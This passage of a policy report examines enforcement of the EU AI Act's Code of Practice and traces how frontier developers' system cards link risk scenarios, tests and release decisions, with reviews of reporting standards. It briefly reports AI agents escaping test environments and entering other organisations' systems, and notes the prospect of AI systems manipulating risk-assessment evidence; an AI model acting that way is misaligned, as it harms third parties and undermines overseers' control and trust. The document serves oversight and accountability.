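The Code is one way to meet the duty. The European Commission describes it in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* as a voluntary tool that independent experts prepared, and confirms that it is adequate for showing compliance. A developer that doesn't sign still has the duty and must show compliance some other way. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues state in the Safety and Security Chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* that even following the Code is not conclusive evidence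 of compliance.

In September 2026 the Commission listed 21 organisations that had signed the whole Code, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security Chapter, the part on systemic risk. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek were not on the list. The Chapter probably does not affect most of the 21 in practice, since the Commission says it concerns only a small number of providers.

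The Commission's page still showed the July 2025 text. The AI Office must review the Code at least every two years, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, so the first review would be due by July 2027. Signatories can decline to sign an updated text and can withdraw at any time. The Code may be temporary, because developers can rely on it only until European standards come into effect, according to the Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. A taskforce of signatories, chaired by the AI Office, discusses how to apply the Code. One of its meetings covered how to identify harmful manipulation scenarios, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*.

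### Enforcement since August 2026

Providers have had these duties since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the Commission can now demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, require corrective measures, and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

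According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the safety questions concerned security, independent external evaluations and monitoring after release.

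On 6 November the Commission sent more specific questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had escaped from test environments and entered other organisations' systems. Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* reports that the Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, which models were responsible and how the companies had changed their practices. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission lacked a complete picture. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that it had learned of some cases from the press. Virkkunen added that requests for information always come first and that investigations may follow.

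Lawyers dispute whether the AI Act applies to these incidents (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reports that the doubt is whether the Act covers models that escape from testing. The Code covers a model's whole life, including development before release, so OpenAI and Anthropic have accepted in principle that they should manage such risks. But a voluntary code can't extend the law, and if the Act doesn't cover testing, the Commission could not fine them for failures during testing.

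The AI Office also has few people to check what developers send it. Agence Europe reports that 40 of the office's 140 staff work on AI safety. In November 2026, several campaign groups and researchers wrote to EU leaders that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations, and that the EU should build the capacity to verify them. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the letter gives evaluation results as one example. An official can check the reasoning in a Model Report for gaps with little equipment, but repeating a large test on a frontier model takes specialists and computing power.

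### From scenarios to a decision in the Code's text

Measure 2.1 of the Code lists four risks that every signatory must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Under Measure 2.2, the developer writes an "appropriate" number of scenarios for each risk, in "appropriate" detail. The hospital scenario would be one of the cyberattack scenarios.

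Measure 3.2 requires evaluations that suit the model and the risk. They must include some open-ended testing, in which testers look for behaviour that nobody predicted. They also need external validity, meaning the results are a fair guide to what the model would do outside the test. A developer can support a claim of external validity by recording how the test differs from reality.

Measure 3.3 covers risk modelling, which means specifying the paths by which the harm could occur. The modelling must build on the scenarios and take the evaluation results into account. Measure 3.4 requires an estimate of probability and severity, which may be a number or only a label such as "moderate".

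The developer compares that estimate with the tiers in its framework, which are the Code's version of capability thresholds (Measure 4.1). The tiers must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not yet reached. OpenAI found that Astra had reached Critical, the highest cyber tier in its public governance framework. OpenAI would need to add a higher tier to satisfy this measure, unless the unpublished version of the framework already has one.

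The Code requires developers to use tiers for the four listed risks, which include harmful manipulation. They can use other criteria only for risks outside the list. OpenAI's public framework has no developed set of tiers for harmful manipulation. The fuller version that OpenAI keeps for the Code may contain one, but outsiders can't tell.

Measure 4.1 also requires a safety margin that allows for improvements in the model after the assessment, weak elicitation and ways around the safeguards. The Code does not set the size of the margin. Suppose the hospital developer tolerates two extra attacks a year and believes the true number could be 50% above its estimate. It should accept the risk only if its estimate is at most 1.3 attacks a year (2 / 1.5).

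Under Measure 4.2, the developer may proceed only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. Otherwise it has to hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risks again. Unlike OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the measure contains no exception for a developer whose competitors go ahead. However, each developer writes its own criteria for acceptable risk and could try to make them depend on what competitors do. It would then have to justify to the AI Office how such criteria keep the risk acceptable.

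### What the Model Report must contain

Under Measure 7.2, the developer gives a detailed justification, including the safety margins, for considering the risks acceptable. It explains how it decided to proceed and whether outsiders influenced the decision. It also states the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold, a form of falsification condition.

Measure 7.3 covers the evidence. The report has to include:

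- the results of the risk modelling, and the risk estimates with reasons for them;
- a comparison between the risk with safeguards and the risk from the fully elicited model (two attacks a year against 20, in the example);
- all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks, with an account of the tasks, the scoring, the elicitation and any human baseline;
- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation;
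- the safeguards and their known limitations.

The word "all" makes it harder to drop an inconvenient test, although the developer still judges which results are relevant. The samples let an official see what the model did. If broken tools had spoiled 20% of the attempts, five random samples would have a 67% chance of including at least one spoiled attempt (1 − 0.8⁵). For a fault in 5% of attempts, the chance falls to 23%, and an official would need 59 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing it. Five samples are therefore likely to reveal only common faults. The AI Office can ask for more, and the developer must in any case add any attempt that materially affects how it understands a risk.

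Measure 7.6 requires the developer to update its Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the report's justification. Such grounds include one of the stated conditions coming true, or a serious incident or near miss involving the model or a similar one. Each update needs a version number, a date and a changelog with reasons, so an official can see whether the developer has changed how it interprets a result. If the developer deliberately changes a model on the market, it has to finish the new assessment before it releases the change. For its most capable models, it normally sends an updated report at least every six months.

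The AI Office must have the report by the time the model goes on the market, but the developer doesn't have to wait for officials to read or approve the report before releasing the model. With the AI Office's agreement, a developer acting in good faith can send the full report up to 15 business days late. It then sends an interim version with the justification for release and any material changes in the risk landscape, but officials may have to wait about three weeks for the test results.

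### The six links in the Code

Most of the six links have some basis in the Code, but its wording is much firmer about the release decision than about the choice of tests.

| Link | What the Code states | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scenario to capability | Risk modelling builds on the scenarios (3.3), and the report gives its results (7.3) | Whether the developer must name the ability that each scenario depends on |
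| 2. Capability to test | Tests suit the risk (3.2), and elicitation matches the misusers in the scenario (Appendix 3.2) | Which test addresses which scenario |
| 3. Test to score threshold | Tiers are measurable (4.1), and the report explains the scoring (7.3) | Which score shows that a model has reached a tier, and whether the developer fixes it before testing |
| 4. Result to finding | The report contains all relevant results and a reasoned risk estimate (7.3) | How the developer should weigh results that conflict |
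| 5. Finding to safeguards | The framework outlines the safeguards for each tier (1.1), and testers attack them (Appendix 3.3) | How much misuse the safeguards have to stop |
| 6. Safeguards to decision | Release only if the risk is acceptable (4.2), with a justification and the conditions that would undermine it (7.2) | Whether the report names the person who decided or records dissent |

The third row offers the weakest protection against post-hoc reinterpretation. A developer has to confirm its framework at least two weeks before it puts the model on the market, then give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. The AI Office should therefore have a dated copy of the tiers before release. But if a tier is worded like OpenAI's Critical level, the developer could still choose what score counts as reaching it after testing is finished.

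### Whether the Code requires a map from scenarios to tests

No measure explicitly requires the developer to list its scenarios and show which tests address each one. There is a good case that the general duties together amount to such a requirement, and the best evidence is in Appendix 3.2. When testers try to bring out a model's abilities, they must at least match what the misusers in the relevant scenario could do. The hospital group could attack many targets, so if it could make 100 attempts with freely available tools, a test with ten attempts and no tools would fall short. Testers cannot meet this standard without knowing which scenario the test is for.

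Other passages also support linking tests to scenarios. Risk modelling has to draw on both the scenarios and the test results, which is hard if nobody has connected them. Samwald and colleagues define "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for the purpose of the assessment, and a test that relates to no scenario would rarely be necessary. They also ask readers to interpret the Code in light of its aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk.

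The Code can be read as not requiring a map from scenarios to tests, because it usually treats each risk as a whole. The developer chooses tests for "cyber offence", estimates that risk and sets tiers for it. It could write five cyber scenarios, test the abilities behind two of them, rely on expert opinion for the other three and still have evaluated the risk. The drafters specified five samples and suggested 20 business days for most evaluations, so they could also have asked for a map if they wanted one. They also require open-ended testing, so they expect some tests that don't correspond to any scenario written in advance.

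The Code seems best read as implying that, for each misuse test a developer relies on, the developer should be able to name the scenario whose actors it tried to match. The Code has no comparable requirement to show that every scenario has a test, so a report could comply even if some scenarios were untested. The developer may also keep the link between test and scenario internal, since the report must describe how testers elicited the model's capabilities but need not name the scenario.

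A developer can remove the doubt with a short table that has one line for each scenario. The line for stage 3 of the hospital attack, keeping the hospital from restoring its systems, might read "no model test; estimate based on how long 12 hospitals took to recover". This would show an official that the developer had considered the stage, and what the estimate was based on. Without the table, the official can take the scenarios from the risk modelling, look for a test of each, and ask about any that lack one. According to Mondaq, Article 91 of the Act allows the Commission to require more information to check compliance, and if the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can carry out its own evaluation of the model.

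### Models that count as "similarly safe"

A developer can do less work on a model that is no more dangerous than one it has already assessed. Appendix 2 calls the earlier model a "safe reference model". To qualify as similarly safe or safer for a given risk, the new model must meet three conditions. First, the developer foresees no materially different scenario for it. Second, its scores on relevant lightweight benchmarks are no higher than the reference model's, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk. Third, the developer knows of no other difference, for example in tools or safeguards, that could materially raise the risk.

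The developer still has to send a Model Report explaining why both models qualify. But it does not need independent external evaluators for that risk, and if the model qualifies for every identified risk, the developer does not have to provide the public summary or the six-monthly updates either. This is sensible for a smaller or cheaper version of an existing model, because a full set of expert tests would mostly repeat old results.

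The comparison depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks. On the multiple-choice version of the Virology Capabilities Test, o3 would have met the condition against o1, although it clearly outperformed o1 on the harder version. The Code requires state-of-the-art benchmarks, which ought to exclude a saturated one, and a developer that knew of the harder result could not ignore it. An official should still check that the reference model scored well below the test's ceiling.

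The evidence about the reference model may be limited. Any model that was on the market before the Chapter was published in July 2025 can serve as a reference if the developer knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable, even if it never went through the Code's full assessment. Tracing the new model's safety assessment can therefore lead back to an older model that has no Model Report.

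The route could also let small increases in risk add up without any single comparison showing a worrying change, if each model that completes the process can be the reference for the next. The Code doesn't clearly rule this out. A developer can avoid the problem by always comparing a new model with the last one that had a full set of expert tests.

If a reference model turns out not to be safe, the developer has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

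### What outside readers can see

The AI Office receives the Model Report without redactions, except where national security law requires them. For the public, Measure 10.2 requires the developer to publish only a summary, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. The developer can remove material to protect its safeguards or commercially sensitive information, and the summary needs only high-level descriptions of the risk assessment results and the safeguards. The measure does not mention the samples, the justification for release or the conditions that would undermine that justification.

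The Code doesn't make clear who decides whether publication is necessary, so in practice the developer will decide first. The developer could argue that the AI Office's scrutiny is enough. The argument for publishing is that outside experts often find faults in published tests, as SecureBio's later work on o3 showed, and that companies building products on a model need to know which risks remain. When a model has newly crossed a threshold, the argument for publishing seems much stronger than the argument against it.

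If a summary or system card doesn't explain why a test is relevant to a harm scenario, the explanation may be in the full Model Report or may not exist. A reader without access to the report can ask the developer which is true. The developer could confirm that the report contains the explanation without revealing anything dangerous.

Outsiders have a few other ways to learn about or challenge an assessment. Unless a model counts as similarly safe, Measure 3.5 requires its developer to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access after release, including to a version with the fewest safeguards. The developer can delay publication of these evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days only in exceptional cases. This would give the evaluators more freedom than METR had when OpenAI could block conclusions that relied on non-public information. Companies that build on a model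 can complain to the Commission about suspected breaches, according to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). The AI Office also has a confidential tool for whistleblowers.

California's SB 53 gives the public a firmer right to a summary, because a large developer that releases a new frontier model there must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, whether or not it considers publication necessary. The developer may redact sensitive details, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can. New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's approach. Neither law explicitly requires developers to connect each scenario with a test, so a published summary could comply and still leave the first two links untraceable. Anyone relying on a disclosure under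 Illinois's SB 315 should check for the same gap by looking for the reasons behind each test as well as the results.

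## A worked trace of one system card

Anthropic published its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026, the day it released the model. This section traces two of its findings. Anthropic judged that AI had not brought a sustained doubling of the pace of Anthropic's research. It also treated the model as able to help people make known types of chemical and biological weapons (a level it calls CB-1), but not novel ones (CB-2).

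The trace uses three sources: the card's executive summary, which gives both of Anthropic's findings and its main reasons for them; the outside testers' summary reproduced in the card; and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. In the tables, "not stated" means that none of these sources contains the item, though the card's detailed chapters may. A link is clear if the sources contain both ends and the reason for joining them, partial if some of this is absent, and missing if there is nothing to follow.

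### Recording versions and dates

A reader should note the version and date of each document before comparing them.

| Document | Date | What it supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 | In force from 8 July 2026 | Scenarios, capability thresholds, planned safeguards, who decides |
| Risk Report | August 2026 | The reasons for accepting the remaining risk |
| Card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | The model with which Anthropic compares Opus 5.5 |
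| Card for Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September 2026 | The findings and the safeguards at release |

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are Anthropic's names for one model released with two levels of safeguards.

Anthropic revised its threshold for novel weapons in May and its threshold for automated research in July. Its June card for Mythos 5 and its September card for Opus 5.5 therefore apply the same wording on novel weapons but different wording on automated research, so their findings on automated research are not directly comparable.

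Anthropic also cites its Frontier Compliance Framework in the card. It explains in the policy that it handles legal requirements that go beyond the policy in separate documents, so a commitment missing from the policy may still appear in one of those.

### Has AI doubled the pace of research?

The card's summary mentions a "2× acceleration" without defining it. Anthropic's policy defines it as making two years of progress, at the baseline rate, in one year. If computing power and the efficiency of algorithms normally each improve threefold in a year, the combined gain is ninefold, and a doubled pace would mean an 81-fold gain (9²) in a year. The new pace must be double both the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without much help from AI. Automation must also plausibly be a substantial cause.

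Models could also reach the threshold by replacing all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Anthropic judges Opus 5.5 "far from" this. The table follows the acceleration route.

| | 1. Scenario to capability | 2. Capability to test | 3. Test to score threshold | 4. Result to finding | 5. Finding to safeguards | 6. Safeguards to decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
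| Text | Scenario (policy): other threats "develop very quickly". Capability (policy): "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress | Card: "our internal measures", plus outside tests | Policy: "double the rate of progress" | Card: no "sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration" | Policy: an "eyes on everything" state for internal AI development, among other measures | Policy: the Responsible Scaling Officer approves deployment decisions. Risk accepted: not stated |
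| Mark | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Clear | Partial |
| Reason | Explains why speed is dangerous, but names no actor or steps | Does not name the internal measures | Gives a number and a baseline, but no index | Covers what Anthropic observes, not what it expects | Lists what would follow if Anthropic reached the threshold | Names who approves, but not what would reverse the decision |

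The fourth link shows why the exact wording matters. The policy counts an expected doubling as well as an observed one, but in the card's summary, Anthropic reports only that its measures do not show a doubling attributable to AI. The summary leaves out Anthropic's expectations, which were the company's basis for declaring the threshold met in November.

The summary also seems to count only the acceleration caused by AI. Suppose progress is exactly twice as fast as before, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. That would meet the policy's condition, but the pace attributable to AI would be only 1.8 times the old one (1 + 0.8 × 1).

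A reader can find this mismatch only because Anthropic's policy is precise. A critic can check much less against OpenAI's threshold of "many hardened real-world critical systems". Anthropic's framework is better than most on this link.

### How Anthropic measures the pace

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that this requires evidence from inside AI companies. One internal measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. The summary of the Mythos Preview card in *Section 2* refers to item response theory, a method from educational testing that uses the same scores to estimate both the difficulty of the tests and the ability of the test-takers. Anthropic compares how fast the index rose before and after a chosen date.

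The policy does not fix the date, and the choice of date can decide the result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best score rises by 5, 5, 6 and 12 points in four successive half-years. Splitting the period in the middle gives 10 points in the first year and 18 in the second, a ratio of 1.8. Splitting it before the last half-year gives about 10.7 points a year before the split and 24 points a year after it, a ratio of 2.25.

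For Mythos Preview in April 2026, the ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.28, depending on the date. Most of that range is above two, so the finding depended on Anthropic's reasons for not crediting AI with the acceleration. Anthropic traced the gains to human research, and found that early claims of large contributions from AI did not hold up when it investigated them. It also pointed out that the index is backward-looking, since a new model cannot have sped up earlier work. That caution is sound, but it gives no reason to think the new model won't speed up future work.

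In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi puts the estimate for the Opus 5.5 card at a speed-up of "at least" 1.5 times, which does not rule out a speed-up of 2 times.

Later figures were higher. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7 times, and that METR estimated 1.9 times in November, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR's figure was higher because it included models that Anthropic had not released. A developer may keep its best models internal for months, so a measure based only on released models can lag behind.

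METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the increase to AI, though with wide uncertainty. It also warned that the index may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. These results came six weeks after the card and used newer data, so they don't prove that the September finding was wrong. But a confidence interval like METR's would not have supported a firm "no".

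Staff estimates were far higher. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees who used the best internal model felt about 12 times as productive, on average. METR gave these informal polls very little weight, as it had with the earlier staff survey for Opus 4.6. Individuals could also gain that much while the company gains much less. Suppose AI makes people 12 times as fast at tasks that took half their time but doesn't speed up the rest, such as waiting for training runs. The same work then takes 54% as long (0.5 + 0.5/12), so it goes only about 1.8 times as fast. The policy likewise distinguishes doubling researchers' productivity from doubling the rate of progress.

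Readers should also check whether a model did any of the rating. Anthropic's August Risk Report, for example, includes a review by Claude of the company's misalignment assessment. Such a review may catch mistakes, but it is still the company's own evidence. Anthropic warns in its policy that AI systems might eventually manipulate the evidence behind risk assessments, and calls for very high standards of evidence by the time research is automated.

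### Which evidence carries the finding

Anthropic bases the September finding on its internal measures and adds that outside tests were "consistent with" it. METR (2026) had ten business days of access and ran those tests on five tasks. One task was a restricted version of a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible, and another tested conceptual reasoning.

METR tried to judge whether using Opus 5.5 would now dramatically accelerate Anthropic's research, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. Task scores help answer the first question, but the second requires information from inside the company. METR states that its work was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies, and that Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved it. The outside tests are therefore supporting evidence, and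 a reader who doubts the internal measures can't rely on METR's work instead to establish the finding.

### "Not stated" and "withheld"

The internal measures in the second cell are "not stated" because nothing in the summary marks them as removed. For METR's November report, by contrast, Anthropic acknowledged removing most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish explains that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. The entry for that evidence should be "withheld", with both reasons, because a reader may accept one and doubt the other.

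METR had also secured the right to disclose whether Anthropic used its power to redact, and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. Outsiders still can't check that evidence, but they know where it is missing. The rule on marking redactions in Anthropic's policy covers public Risk Reports but does not mention system cards, so when a card leaves something out, it is harder to know why.

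### What follows from the finding

The fifth link is clear because the policy lists the measures planned for this threshold. They include projects to achieve unprecedented security, and central logs of all critical AI development, which AI systems search for suspicious behaviour. Once the threshold is reached, the policy also requires outside review of any Risk Report so heavily redacted that readers could not judge its conclusions.

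After declaring the threshold met, Anthropic took a step that is not on the list. At the end of November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced six extra weeks of calibration for each new model before large-scale training. Dima (2026) reports in *Pariul riscant al Anthropic în plină cursă globală pentru inteligența artificială* that the measure runs until January, when the company will decide whether to extend it.

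The most useful addition to this chain would be an estimate of the pace that includes unreleased models, reported with its confidence interval next to the threshold of two. Readers could then have seen in September whether Anthropic had ruled out a doubling or only failed to observe one.

### Known weapons, but not novel ones

Anthropic's policy describes one scenario for known weapons and another for novel weapons. In the first, the people involved have a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. In the second, they are a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. The team has none of the few people, perhaps hundreds worldwide, with the necessary expertise, so the model would have to substitute for one. The harm would be at least comparable to that of COVID-19.

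| | 1. Scenario to capability | 2. Capability to test | 3. Test to score threshold | 4. Result to finding | 5. Finding to safeguards | 6. Safeguards to decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB-1: text | Scenario (policy): people "with basic technical backgrounds" make and use a weapon. Capability (policy): "significantly help" them | Not stated | Not stated | Card: "we treat Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities" | Policy: "classifier guards", access controls and security, among others | Card: "We are deploying Claude Opus 5.5". Risk accepted: not stated |
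| CB-1: mark | Partial: names the actor, but not the obstacle | Missing: matters little, since Anthropic assumes the capability | Missing: matters little, for the same reason | Clear: a precaution, worded as one | Clear: the policy lists the measures | Partial: no remaining risk or condition for reversal |
| CB-2: text | Scenario (policy): "a well-resourced team" develops a novel weapon. Capability (policy): "functionally substitute" for scarce expertise | Card: "our evaluation portfolio" | Not stated | Card: no improvement on "several of the weaknesses" that disqualified Mythos 5.1 | Card: "the same expanded biological safeguards" as Fable 5.1 | Card: "We are deploying Claude Opus 5.5". Risk accepted: not stated |
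| CB-2: mark | Clear: names the actor, the obstacle and the model's part | Partial: does not name the tests | Missing: no result that would count as reaching CB-2 | Partial: gives a reason, but does not name the weaknesses | Partial: goes beyond the finding without explaining why | Partial: no remaining risk or condition for reversal |

The two missing cells for CB-1 matter little because Anthropic applies the safeguards anyway. For CB-2, Anthropic has to show that the model lacks the capability.

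The scenario for CB-2 is unusually well specified. Anthropic's baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023, so it excludes the help that people already get from newer models. By comparison, Google's cyber threshold of "sufficient uplift" does not specify what obstacle the actor faces or how much the model must contribute.

Anthropic is probably not keeping the missing score threshold secret, since its policy does not specify which evaluations will decide a finding. It published score thresholds for several biology tests in its 2025 cards, so security does not prevent it from publishing at least some thresholds.

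### A comparison with a close call

Anthropic bases its CB-2 finding mainly on a comparison with Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 "differed only modestly" from that model on the biology and chemistry tests and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. Anthropic does not state in the summary whether Opus 5.5 did better or worse.

The comparison is only as reliable as the judgment on the earlier model, and that judgment was close. According to *claude fable 5*, a text copy of Anthropic's June card, the finding that Mythos 5 did not reach CB-2 was "much less clear" than for earlier models. Anthropic thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. If one model is near the threshold, a later model could cross it with only a modest improvement.

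The conclusion therefore depends largely on the weaknesses. "Several" need not mean all, so if Mythos 5.1 had five disqualifying weaknesses and Opus 5.5 had overcome two, the finding would still hold as long as at least one of the other three was enough to stop the team. Readers can't check this without knowing what the weaknesses are.

The reader also needs to know whether the team in the scenario could work around the model's weaknesses. Among the weaknesses listed in the July card for Claude Opus 5 were that the model spent time on unproductive checks of its own work and made tasks more complicated than necessary. In a review of the card, *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi argues that no competent user would let a model sit idle for eight hours during an expensive 24-hour study, and that the test should show what such a user could get from it.

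The strength of this objection depends on who can correct the model. A team of recent PhDs could restart an idle model or tell it to simplify a plan, so those weaknesses shouldn't rule out CB-2. If only a world-leading specialist would notice a mistake, the model has not replaced the specialist, and the weakness is a good reason for the finding. Anthropic says the weaknesses of Opus 5.5 limit its ability to "substitute for scarce human expertise", which suggests that only such a specialist would notice them. A trial in which people with the team's skills supervise the model and try to correct it would provide evidence on this.

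### Safeguards beyond the finding

The policy ties an expanded set of biological safeguards to CB-2. Anthropic applies what appear to be these safeguards to Opus 5.5, although it finds that the model has not reached that level. This reduces the danger if that finding is wrong, and it is a sensible response to a close judgment. If uncertainty is the reason, Anthropic could have said so in one sentence of the summary.

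A different finding would still have had consequences. For CB-2, Anthropic also plans to identify the most worrying routes to such weapons and advise policymakers on detecting them early.

Most of the evidence that the safeguards work is outside the summary, though the summary does mention that the model did better than Opus 5 in long conversations about biological weapons. Anthropic says the public bounties on its biological weapons classifiers ended on 11 September, 11 days before the release. The bounties are useful evidence about the filters, but they did not test this model with its filters in place. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that organisations whose biological research is impeded by the safeguards can apply to a verification programme, a route that needs separate evidence.

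The reader has to return to the policy to trace the decision. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer make the final judgment on each Risk Report and on any release plans that depend on it. The report must explain why the benefits justify the remaining risks. OpenAI disclosed less about who accepted the risk of GPT-6 Astra.

However, the August report covered models as of mid-July, before the release of Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5. The policy requires a separate published risk analysis for a new model only if it is significantly more capable than every model Anthropic has already publicly analysed. The claim that Opus 5.5 differs only modestly from Mythos 5.1 therefore supports both the CB-2 finding and the decision to release Opus 5.5 without a new Risk Report.

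The most useful addition to this chain would be a list of the disqualifying weaknesses, each with the test result that would show a model had overcome it. Anthropic could describe them in general terms, such as "cannot recover from a failed plan without an expert", and give the technical details to an outside reviewer. Readers of the next system card could then see how many of these weaknesses remained.

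## What reviewers found in published reports and frameworks

Tracing the Opus 5.5 card revealed unnamed tests, a missing score threshold and no stated condition for reversing the release decision. Reviewers who examined other reports and frameworks have found many of the same gaps. Much of their work dates from 2025 and concerns older models, but it covers more developers and uses marking schemes that any reader can reuse.

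### STREAM, a standard for reporting tests

STREAM is a checklist of 28 criteria for reporting benchmarks of chemical and biological ability. McCaslin and colleagues published it in August 2025 after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. A reviewer marks each criterion as satisfied (one point), partly satisfied (half a point) or not satisfied.

| Group | Criteria | What a report has to state |
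|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The scenario behind the test, what its scores would mean, and an example question |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | The number and type of questions, and who or what grades the answers |
| Model elicitation | 3 | The model version, the safeguards active during the test, and the effort to bring out the model's ability |
| Model performance | 3 | Representative scores, their uncertainty, and results under other conditions |
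| Baseline performance | 5 | How people did on the test, or why there is no human comparison |
| Results interpretation | 5 | The conclusion, the evidence for it, and what would overturn it |

The threat relevance group covers the early links of the chain. To earn half a point on its first criterion, a report must name the ability the test measures and describe the scenario, including the type of actor, the kind of weapon and the help the model would give. A full point also requires a short reason why the test suits that scenario and a note of any major limitation.

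McCaslin and colleagues give an example of a good answer, two short paragraphs long, from an imaginary developer. In it, the actors are a small group with about $15,000 and at most an undergraduate science degree, and their obstacle is specialised laboratory technique. The test is to identify what went wrong in various virology experiments. The developer chose it because its consultants often describe such troubleshooting as a necessary step, and it admits that the questions don't specifically include pathogens with a history of use as weapons.

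To meet the second criterion, a developer must state which scores would rule the ability in or out, and whether it set them before or after the test. It can also get the full point by saying that the test did not contribute much to its conclusion. That is sensible for a background test, but a developer who said this about every test would struggle in the last group, where it has to connect its conclusion to the evidence. For the third criterion, the developer must give an example question with an answer. It can black out sensitive parts, but should say whether the example is typical.

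Results interpretation applies once to the whole report. Besides falsification conditions, it covers the overall conclusion, a prediction of how near-future models will score, any notable disagreement about the results, and how long staff had to interpret the results before release. Readers can check the prediction when the next model is released. The time matters because a team that gets its results two days before a launch has little chance to act on a surprising one.

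STREAM assesses only how a test is reported. A developer could run a poor test, describe it fully and get full marks, and McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the standard to judge whether a model is safe. The standard also doesn't cover what comes after the finding, including whether the safeguards suffice or who accepted the remaining risk.

STREAM gives credit only for what the model's own report contains, so a low mark does not always mean that a link is missing. In the Opus 5.5 trace, the scenarios came from Anthropic's policy, and Anthropic would get no credit for them unless the card repeated them.

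### What three reports from 2025 left out

Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from April to June 2025. Two analysts independently marked most of the tests, then all three authors met to settle disagreements, in a few cases by majority vote. For Gemini, only one analyst did the first marking. Reed and colleagues sent their draft judgments to each company's safety team and considered any objections before finalizing the marks.

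Of the 23 criteria in the reviewers' tally, 16 were at least partly met by one or more reports, and eight of those were fully met. No report met the other seven, which included providing example questions, full details of elicitation, and concrete falsification conditions.

These totals combine the best of all three reports, and the reporting on individual tests met far fewer criteria. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one of its o3 tests, but only eight of 22 for another. Anthropic's best-reported test met 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's met five of 19. For a virology test that all three companies used, Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals but not the human experts' scores, while the other two gave the scores but not the intervals. Reed and colleagues conclude that each developer could improve its reports by copying the others.

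Google DeepMind compared Gemini only with its own earlier models and gave no expert scores, so readers could see progress but not whether the ability had become worrying. Reed and colleagues looked up expert scores on the same six tests and found that Gemini beat the experts on three and plausibly matched them on the other three. The experts had taken a harder version of the virology test, however, so the comparison needs care.

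In their review of Anthropic, Reed and colleagues single out the private set of 33 questions about biological weapons. Without an example, readers can't tell whether the questions test the ability to recall facts or to plan a project, and those abilities would matter to very different actors.

All three reports came out before STREAM existed, so the developers could not have followed it. The three reviewers helped to write STREAM, so their marks are not an independent test of whether its criteria are the right ones. They chose reports that were among the most detailed of their time, so the average report that spring was probably worse.

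A broader survey, *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025), found larger gaps in what reports disclose about the testers. It assessed 20 evaluation reports published by developers and outside testers between 2023 and early 2025. Only seven contained anything about the testers' access to the model and their resources, and only three about how the testers were chosen and paid. None covered either subject thoroughly. Readers need this information to interpret a low score, which means little if the testers had two days and a restricted version of the model.

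### Strong scores without an explanation

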